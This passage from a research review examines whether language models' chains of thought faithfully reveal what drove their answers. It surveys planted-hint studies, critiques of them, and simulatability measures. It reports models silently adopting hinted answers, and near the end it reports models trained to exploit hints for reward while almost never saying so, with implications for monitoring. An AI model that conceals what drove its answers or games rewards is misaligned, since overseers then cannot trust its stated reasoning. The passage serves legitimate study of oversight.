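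These rates are low, but they may be an improvement on earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary language models. The kind of hint also matters. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

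### How the rates looked in 2026

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often.

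DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgment could all have contributed. The standard matters, as Young showed by scoring the same reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search accepted any reasoning with a suitable phrase, such as "the professor believes", and three other models judged the rest. The table omits one kind of hint, which only changed the order of the answers, because it contained no text to look for.

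| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data contain it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

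Young concluded that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. Under the second method, however, models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. A model can mention the opinion without admitting that it determined the answer, and such cases are counted differently under the two methods. A rate of acknowledgment therefore means little unless the researcher says what counted as an acknowledgment.

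The result also depends on whether researchers examine the models' reasoning or their final answers. A simple keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found almost no cases in which the answer mentioned a hint that the reasoning left out.

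Some switches may have nothing to do with the hint. A model that is unsure of a four-option question may change its answer by chance, and if it first chose the correct option, one in three random changes will land on the hinted one. The model can't be expected to acknowledge a hint that had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a random change is less likely to match the hint, and by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

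### Is an unmentioned hint proof of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network performs a vast number of operations at once, so any short description of its computation must leave things out. A chain of thought may omit the hint and still describe other parts of the process correctly.

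They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the relevant chains did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the chains that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, reasoning that if the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to it. In many settings more than 20% of the chains passed, and in one 60% did. In another test, they altered the model to make it "unlearn" one step of the chain at a time, and counted the chain as faithful if unlearning any step changed the answer. For one of the models, at least half of the chains that could be tested passed.

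These results show that the tests measure different things, but not that the planted-hint test is wrong. A chain of thought can contribute to the answer and still omit what started the reasoning. For example, a model may adopt the professor's answer, write an argument for it, and then use that argument in producing its final answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question many times. With hints from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They took the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But some rise is inevitable whenever a chain has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each chain had only a 13% chance, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, yet a user, who normally reads one chain, would miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts made little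 difference when hints were hidden in the question's data or in visual marks, so the models almost never mentioned those hints.

### Comparing the explanation with the causes

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most tests of faithfulness compare some of a model's outputs with others, and so measure whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation matches its inner workings. The objection applies equally to fidelity. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. They call this a measure of self-consistency too, but one that considers how the model used its input. It assumes that a faithful explanation draws on the same words as the answer, which is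 reasonable but unproven.

Matton and colleagues, in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), test whether the concepts a model cites in its explanations are the ones that affect its answers. They change one concept in a question, such as a patient's age, and estimate the effect on the model's answer. They also estimate how often the model's explanations cite that concept as an influence. The more closely the two estimates correlate across concepts, the more faithful they consider the model. A model that often cites symptoms and never age would score badly if age changes its answers more. This test is closer to the definition of faithfulness than output agreement is, and it would have exposed the rule about patients who can't stand.

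Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think this approach has the usual drawbacks of changing one feature at a time. It can miss combined effects, and on breast-cancer data it produced medically inconsistent patient records. They also think planted hints will stop working as a test because better models are harder to mislead. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. Hints still influenced the models in Young's study, which adopted the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

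Mayne and colleagues instead measured simulatability on real cases. They took descriptions of people from seven data sets, including one on heart disease, and asked a model for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second, real person who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

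(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations that raise predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80% score a third, because they gain 10 of the possible 30 points. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The average by subject ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, for instance, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated reason was a preference for not intervening, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

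Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations contained anything that only that model could supply by replacing them with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. Scores fell in every family, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They see this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But by the same figures, the replacements achieved 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the gain came from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer. Similarly, trees that had learned from the data alone matched much of what Dancey's networks did.

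In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar two-stage test with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two stages but keeps the background text fixed and changes the question. Comparing results with and without an explanation has evidently become standard. This improves on the fidelity scores of the 1990s, when researchers seldom reported how well a reader or a tree could do without the network's help.

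### Is stated reasoning an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. They were responding to a common practice, having found that 244 of 1,000 papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, so the problem does not depend on artificial hints.

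A few weeks after Barez and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took the other side in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR accepts that nobody should take a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and its experiments suggested that it might. METR recommends thinking of the chain as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a story about its reasoning. If a task is hard enough, the model may be unable to do it without the scratchpad.

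The two positions concern different uses and are largely compatible. Suppose a model mentions an improper influence in 25% of the cases that the influence affects. That rate is far too low for a patient who wants to know why the model recommended an operation, because the patient has only one explanation to go by. A developer who reads the explanations for 20 affected cases has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one mention, if the cases are independent.

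That argument is weakest where developers most need it. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time. At 2%, the chance of seeing at least one mention in 20 cases falls to 33%. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear reason to misreport how they decided, and they consider it an open question how those results apply to a model that is trying to hide its reasoning.
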